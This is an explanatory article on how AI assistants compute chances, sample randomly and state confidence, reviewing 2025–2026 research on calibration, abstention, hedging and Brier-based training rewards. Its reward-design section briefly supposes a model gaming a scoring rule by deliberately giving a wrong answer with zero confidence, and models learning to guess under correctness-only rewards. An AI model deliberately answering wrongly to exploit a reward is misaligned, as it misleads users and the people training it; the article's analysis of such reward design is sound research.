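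### Calculating, sampling and updating

The safest way to get a known chance from an assistant is to have it write and run the calculation. For example, it can count five-card hands to find that the chance of at least one ace is 0.341. A developer should not read the chance off the model's token probabilities or estimate it by having the model simulate a thousand hands without running code.

The assistant should call a random number generator for anything that has to be random, such as dealing cards, assigning patients to treatments, choosing which servers to inspect or deciding where the right answer goes in a multiple-choice test. If it can't run code, the application can put a fresh random number in the prompt. Gu and colleagues found that strong models could convert supplied random numbers into samples from a simple distribution, though this can fail when the conversion is complicated.

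Prompting tricks are a weaker substitute. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in which the model produces samples through several steps of arithmetic. This method came closest to the target in 24 of 25 combinations of model and distribution, but that doesn't show its samples are random enough to rely on.

A model can produce the right frequencies and still be predictable. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could see all its earlier choices, it picked the digits 0 to 9 about equally often, but it tended to avoid digits it had just used. Someone who noticed this could predict its next choice better than chance. Developers testing a sampler should therefore check for patterns in the order of the results as well as counting them.

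An assistant needs the counts as well as the rate to update a probability. If software shortens a long conversation and keeps the rate but drops the counts, the assistant can no longer tell how confident to be in the rate.

Including the count is not enough, since several models ignored it or gave it too much weight when they answered directly. The assistant should add the old and new counts explicitly, preferably in code. A developer can check whether it does so correctly by giving it a summary of 64 tosses with 32 heads, followed by 16 tosses with 12 heads. If the assistant started by treating every bias as equally likely, it should answer (32 + 12 + 1)/(64 + 16 + 2) ≈ 0.55.

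## What a stated confidence should mean

An assistant that passes this test with 0.55 might add that it is 80% confident. The 80% can't be the chance of heads, which it has just put at 55%. Verbalized confidence is a probability or expression of certainty that a language model writes in its answer, and it helps only readers who know what it refers to. "80% confident" could mean any of these:

- The event has an 80% probability.
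- The answer has an 80% probability of being marked correct.
- The model would give the same answer 80% of the time if asked again.
- The estimate is fairly firm, so new evidence would not move it far.

For a quiz question, one number can express both how likely the answer is to be true and how likely it is to be marked correct, because a competent grader would mark "Canberra is Australia's capital" correct exactly when it is true. When the answer is itself a probability, the chance that the event happens and the chance that the answer is marked correct are different quantities.

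Suppose a user asks for the chance that each of two dice will show a six on its next roll, and the assistant answers 1/6 for both. That estimate has a weight of 10,000 rolls for the die from a laboratory that tests its dice, but only 60 rolls for the die from a box of homemade dice.

| Meaning | Tested die | Homemade die | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a six | 0.167 | 0.167 | Roll the die |
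| Probability that 1/6 is right to within 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.16 | Measure the die's chance of a six |
| Share of repeated answers that say 1/6 | about 100% | about 100% | Ask again |
| New estimate after 120 sixes in 600 rolls | 0.169 | 0.197 | Show the assistant the rolls |

A person betting on the next roll should treat the two dice alike, even though the assistant should be nearly sure of its figure for one and doubt its figure for the other. The margin "to within 0.01" is necessary because no physical die has a chance of exactly 1/6, so confidence in the exact figure should be close to zero even for a very good die.

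If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model making its best guess should say "heads" every time, so asking it repeatedly won't reveal the probability. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) therefore recommends asking the model to write the probability out.

Counting repeats also requires deciding which answers are the same. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, imagines a model that gives a 45% probability to the phrase "urgent review" for a patient and 15% to "immediate escalation". Rewording the prompt without adding information might change these to 20% and 40%. The most likely phrase changes, but the total for urgent care is 60% both times. Before treating that total as the probability that the case is urgent, Dixon calibrates it against cases with known probabilities, which might change it to 51%. In experiments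 with two models, these calibrated probabilities were more accurate than the ones the models wrote out.

Finally, a model can repeat a mistake. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions and then sampled three more answers to each. All three extra answers agreed with the wrong one for four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

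### Two claims in one sentence

When an assistant says "The chance of a six is 1/6, and I am 99% sure of that calculation," it makes one claim about the die and another about its own work. Repeated rolls test the first claim. If 1/6 is right, forecasting it on every roll will give an average Brier score of 1/6 × 5/6 = 0.139 over many rolls, and no forecaster could expect to do better. Checking the calculation tests the second claim, and a single roll is almost no evidence about it.

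An evaluator who confuses the two numbers will give a perfect answer a bad score. Treating the 1/6 as the assistant's confidence that its answer is correct gives a squared error of (1 − 1/6)² = 0.69. Treating the 99% as the probability of a six gives an average squared error of 0.82. Both scores look like those of a badly underconfident or overconfident system.

Instead of a two-part report, an AI could give a single probability that already allows for the 1% chance of a mistake. Here that probability must lie between 0.165 and 0.175, and it is still 1/6 if a mistake is no more likely to favor one face than another. Someone who has to bet now and can't learn anything more needs only this number.

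The second part becomes valuable when the decision-maker can find something out first. Suppose replacing a pump costs $1,000 and a failure costs $5,000, so the owner should replace any pump with more than a 20% chance of failing. An assistant puts two pumps at 15%. For pump A, the 15% comes from a long record of very similar pumps. For pump B, the assistant's model gives 10%, and the assistant is 90% sure that the model applies. The other 10% is the chance that the water is corrosive, in which case the risk is 60%:

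0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%.

With no further information, the owner should keep both pumps, at an expected cost of $750 each. A water test would let the owner keep pump B if the water is clean, at an expected cost of $500, or replace it for $1,000 if it isn't. The expected cost after testing is 0.9 × $500 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $550, so the test is worth up to $200. The test is worth nothing for pump A, because its 15% doesn't depend on whether the water is clean. An owner who is given only the 15% figure for each pump can't tell which one to investigate.

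"10%, and I am 90% sure of the model" would not have been enough either, because the owner also needs to know that the risk is 60% if the water is corrosive. If the risk were 10% in that case too, the test would be pointless. A good two-part report therefore gives the all-things-considered probability for immediate use, then says what could be wrong with the basis for that number and how much the number would change.

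Often the second number adds nothing:

- The question is factual, and the first number is already the probability that the answer is right. "90% sure it's Canberra, and 80% sure of the 90%" gives the reader nothing to do with the 80%.
- The first number already includes the doubt, as pump B's 15% does, and the reader has no way to investigate further.
- The assistant attaches the same confidence to every answer, as with the card assistant's 96%. Its developers can publish that figure once.
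- No realistic error would change the decision.

### How well stated confidence tracks accuracy

Nearly all research on verbalized confidence concerns the probability that an answer is correct. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) traces the early work back to 2022, when researchers trained GPT-3 to predict how often it would be right. A 2023 study found that chat models' stated numbers were better calibrated than their token probabilities, but later work found that the stated numbers were still too high.

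Stated confidence was still too high, on average, in the models of 2025. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The gap depended on difficulty. The models were overconfident about logic puzzles, where they scored 58.6% on average, and underconfident about science trivia and reading comprehension, which they found easy. People show the same pattern, known as the hard-easy effect. It doesn't require a special psychological explanation, because any confidence that responds only partly to difficulty will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

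Newer models show it too. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six of them an easy chart-reading quiz and scored 102 answers from each.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.9% | 96.1% |
| Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Grok-4.6 | 88.7% | 94.1% |
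| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% |

Four of the six models were underconfident, and GPT-5.6-sol's confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly. Sánchez also had models answer questions from a folder of financial documents. When the folder also contained irrelevant files, accuracy ranged from 68% to 81%, and on questions that needed five linked facts it fell as low as 38%. Sánchez reports that models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, and argues that each claim should come with a pointer to its source. Someone who has to sign off on the answer can check a source, unlike a percentage.

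A model's average confidence can match its accuracy without its confidence in individual answers reliably separating right ones from wrong ones. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most models available in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points. The leading models a month later were close to calibrated, and GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. But even among the July models, average confidence was at most 12.4 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

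*ConfidenceBench*, by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), has 200 four-option questions meant to provoke different kinds of error. They cover physical situations, exact arithmetic, the wording of famous books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, at 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

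One volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. The volunteer got 70.5% right and would have scored 0.208 by stating 70.5% confidence every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% right and would have scored 0.143 by always stating 82.7%. Varying confidence from answer to answer therefore improved the volunteer's score by 0.103, but Gemini's by only 0.040.

Smaller models can be far worse. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy, and some replies contained no confidence that software could read. By contrast, Meyer and colleagues found that stated confidence separated right from wrong trivia answers with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96, compared with 0.77 to 0.79 for agreement among repeated answers. Those figures are rough because each model made only eight or nine errors.

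So a stated 90% from a strong 2026 model is worth something, but how much depends on the kind of question.

### Confidence and the decision to answer

A model's stated confidence may track whether it will commit to an answer more closely than whether the answer is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested eight models, which answered questions and rated their confidence. Each model then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with an average AUC advantage of 0.16.

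Part of that gap could be automatic. If a model withholds every answer it rates below some level, its ratings will predict its choices perfectly, however well or poorly they predict correctness. Kumaran therefore took four models that answered without reasoning and removed the part of the rating that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model would withhold an answer (median AUC 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing) but not whether the answer was right (0.49). This suggests that stated confidence partly expresses readiness to stand by an answer. The inference assumes that token probabilities capture most of the model's information about whether it is right. That is less plausible for models that reason first, whose stated confidence was often a better guide to correctness than their token probabilities.

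*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) shows that something like confidence inside a model affects what it does. GPT-4o got 63.7% of a set of multiple-choice questions right when it had to answer every one. When it could decline, it declined 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right. It was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence, measured from calibrated token probabilities, was about 77%.

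The researchers then changed the internal signal in another model, Gemma 3 27B. They compared its internal activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted the difference while it worked on new ones. The model declined 66.5% of questions when they lowered confidence as far as they could and 7.0% when they raised it. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the change mostly affected how willing the model was to answer. However, the researchers defined high confidence partly by how little probability the model gave to declining, so some of the effect may come from directly changing that probability.

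The instruction "answer only if you are more than 80% sure" is therefore meaningful, but developers need to test it. The wording that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma, which declined fewer than 5% of questions at every threshold below 80%. Of 20 paraphrases tested, 13 made Gemma decline more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.

### Numbers, words and "I don't know"

The same model can seem cautious or reckless depending on how it has to express its doubt. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested the small model Qwen3-4B on short puzzles. In one example, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, but not the white one, and the model is asked whether it is in the blue box. The story doesn't settle the question, so the model should express uncertainty.

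| How the model could express doubt | Unsettled puzzles on which it expressed certainty |
|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 14% |
| Saying "I don't know" | 27% |
| A confidence score from 1 to 5 | 80% |

The researchers found 20 internal features that produced words like "might". Strengthening them corrected 32 of 34 errors in wording and 30 of 82 failures to say "I don't know", but only 1 of 241 false scores of 5. In this model, the confidence score was nearly disconnected from the features that produced the hedges. The result comes from one small model with its reasoning switched off, and the scoring counted even a 4 as uncertain, so larger models may well behave differently.

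Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared confidence expressed in words and in numbers in larger models. They trained a small program on people's ratings to turn hedged sentences into percentages. These are the results for GPT-5-mini on a set of general-knowledge questions.

| Source of the confidence | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
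| Hedges in ordinary answers | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Hedges when told to hedge if unsure | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| A stated number | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Agreement in meaning among repeated answers | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The numbers were too high on average, but they separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the hedges did. A developer with a calibration record should prefer the numbers and recalibrate them. Someone reading a single answer without such a record might be less misled by the hedges.

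"I don't know" suits questions where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. But the user can't see what threshold the assistant used, or tell whether it declined at 77% confidence or 20%. An assistant that declines can still give its best guess and a probability, so the user can apply a different threshold.

### How people read "possible" and "probably"

Hedges work only if the reader takes them as the writer intended. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on human communication, reports that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People read the same word as a higher probability if the event is common. They also take "possible" to mean something likelier when a doctor is talking about deafness than about insomnia, even if both are equally common.

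Numbers are also open to some interpretation. Listeners take 50% as approximate and 52% as exact, so an assistant that says 52% when it has only a rough idea is claiming precision it doesn't have.

Ulmer and colleagues argue that models should follow human usage when they express uncertainty. Users already know how to read hedges, and many are uncomfortable with numbers. They also tend to treat a fluent assistant like a human speaker, so they will assume it is sure if it never hedges. Their review cites a March 2025 test in which ChatGPT wrongly identified the sources of news excerpts 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its replies and never declined to answer.

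But people also hedge for reasons unrelated to probability. They soften a criticism to be polite, hedge more when talking to a boss, and sound surer than they are when they want to persuade. Ulmer and colleagues say researchers need to understand these influences, and they found that commercial models' hedging already shifts with the topic and the conversation. A user asking about a pump doesn't want the assistant's "probably" to depend on who is asking. It seems best for the assistant to use words as readers will understand them, but not to copy people's habits about when to hedge. "Unlikely, about 1 in 6" does this, because the number fixes what "unlikely" means.

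Even the confidence a word conveys is hard to measure. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings of hedged sentences and kept 12,762, after rejecting ratings far from the average for each level of confidence. This removed careless raters, but it must also have removed people who honestly read the hedges differently. The program trained on the remaining ratings came within about 7 points of the average reader, but it will be much further from some individual readers.

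### Training a model to report honestly

Developers can also train models to state better confidences. Reasoning models learn largely by reinforcement learning, in which software gives each attempt at a problem a reward and adjusts the model to get higher rewards. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, whatever confidence the model states. A wild guess with a 10% chance of being right then gets 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" gets 0, so the model learns to guess.

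Damani and colleagues add a Brier term. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. Then

reward = c − (q − c)².

Suppose an answer has a true 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.98 | 0.41 |

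The honest report has an expected reward of 0.7 × 0.91 − 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.49. Inflating the confidence to 0.99 raises the reward by 0.09 when the answer is right and lowers it by 0.49 when it is wrong. With the usual reward, all three reports would have an expected reward of 0.70.

In general, if the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p² − (q − p)².

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by trading accuracy for calibration. Without the separate reward for correctness, it could get a perfect Brier score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

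Some scoring rules that reward honest confidence can't replace the Brier term. The logarithmic score also makes q = p the best report, but its penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 1. When this score is added to the reward for correctness, a model that honestly reports 50% confidence in its answer earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It would do better by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting zero confidence, which earns 0.

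*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward from the needs of users. In its derivation, each user relies on an answer only if the stated confidence q exceeds a personal threshold t, which is higher for more careful users. The user gains 1 − t if the answer is right and loses t if it is wrong. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average gain is cq − q²/2, where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is exactly half of Damani and colleagues' reward, so a model trained on that reward is in effect serving users with every level of caution.

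Damani and colleagues tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B with 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They had deleted some of those paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
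| With the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The correctness-only model scored the same as if it had claimed 100% confidence every time. The Brier term removed most of its calibration error while barely reducing accuracy. It also improved calibration on unfamiliar questions, where ordinary training had made calibration worse. Asking the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty before answering lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

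The trained model was much worse at spotting its own mistakes. If it had stated 62% for every answer, its Brier score would have been about 0.235, not far from the 0.21 it achieved. An error of 0.21 on other datasets is also large. Among later methods, *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a Brier score to the probabilities a model assigns to each possible confidence figure, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

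All these methods train a model to state the probability that a grader will mark its answer correct. If a model trained this way is asked for the chance of rolling a six, it should answer 1/6 with a confidence near 99%, which is right only if the reader knows that the 99% refers to the answer 1/6. If the answer key lists 1/6 for every die, the model will learn to give that answer with 99% confidence for loaded dice too.

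### Tests an evaluator can run

The evaluator should ask for the event's probability and the assistant's confidence in it as separate, labeled numbers, and score each one. Given 200 problems about dice, cards and pumps, the evaluator would compare the event probabilities with what happened. Wherever someone can work out or measure the right probability, the evaluator would also compare the assistant's confidence with whether its answer was within an agreed margin of that value. Some problems should contain traps, such as a loaded die or a missing card. If the assistant is as confident on the trap problems it gets wrong as on the rest, its stated confidence is no use for deciding which answers to check.

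Errors in stated confidence are quick to spot when the true chance is known. If an assistant gives a fair die a 20% chance of landing on six, we can see the mistake immediately because the true chance is one in six. From outcomes alone, it would take about 500 rolls for the gap to reach two standard errors. Michael and colleagues used US life tables to build a test of this kind, called LifeEval. The test gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses their age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The actual probability for that guess can be calculated from the tables, so the test can assess the guess and the stated confidence separately.

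| Model | Average stated probability | Average actual probability | Rise in overconfidence with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.09 |
| OpenAI o3 | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 1.00 |

In the last column, 0 means that confidence fell as fast as the chance of success, and 1 means that confidence didn't respond to difficulty at all. The five reasoning models did much better than the six chat models, although all 11 are now old. When a guess had to be within one year to count as correct, the models gave an average probability of 34.2% of being right, but only 9.6% of their guesses were.

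An easy way to check whether a stated confidence is stable enough to use is to rephrase the request. When Meyer and colleagues asked for confidence in the same answers using different but equivalent wording, the figures moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. Under a rule that accepts answers above 0.8, these shifts would have reversed 4% to 9% of decisions.

Confidence can be tested for coherence without knowing the correct answers. Damani and colleagues asked the same question many times, averaged the confidence attached to each different answer, and added up the averages. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. A model that is 90% sure of one answer in some runs and 80% sure of a different answer in others has a total of 1.7. After training with the Brier term, totals were close to 1 on the kind of question used in training but still often above 1 on other kinds.

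For the die, an evaluator can ask about "six" and "not six" in separate conversations. The two event probabilities should add up to 1, but the assistant's confidences in its two calculations should not, since it can be 99% sure both that the chance of a six is 1/6 and that the chance of anything else is 5/6. If two unlabeled "confidence" figures add up to 1.98, the assistant is rating its calculations, and nobody should use those figures to bet on the die.
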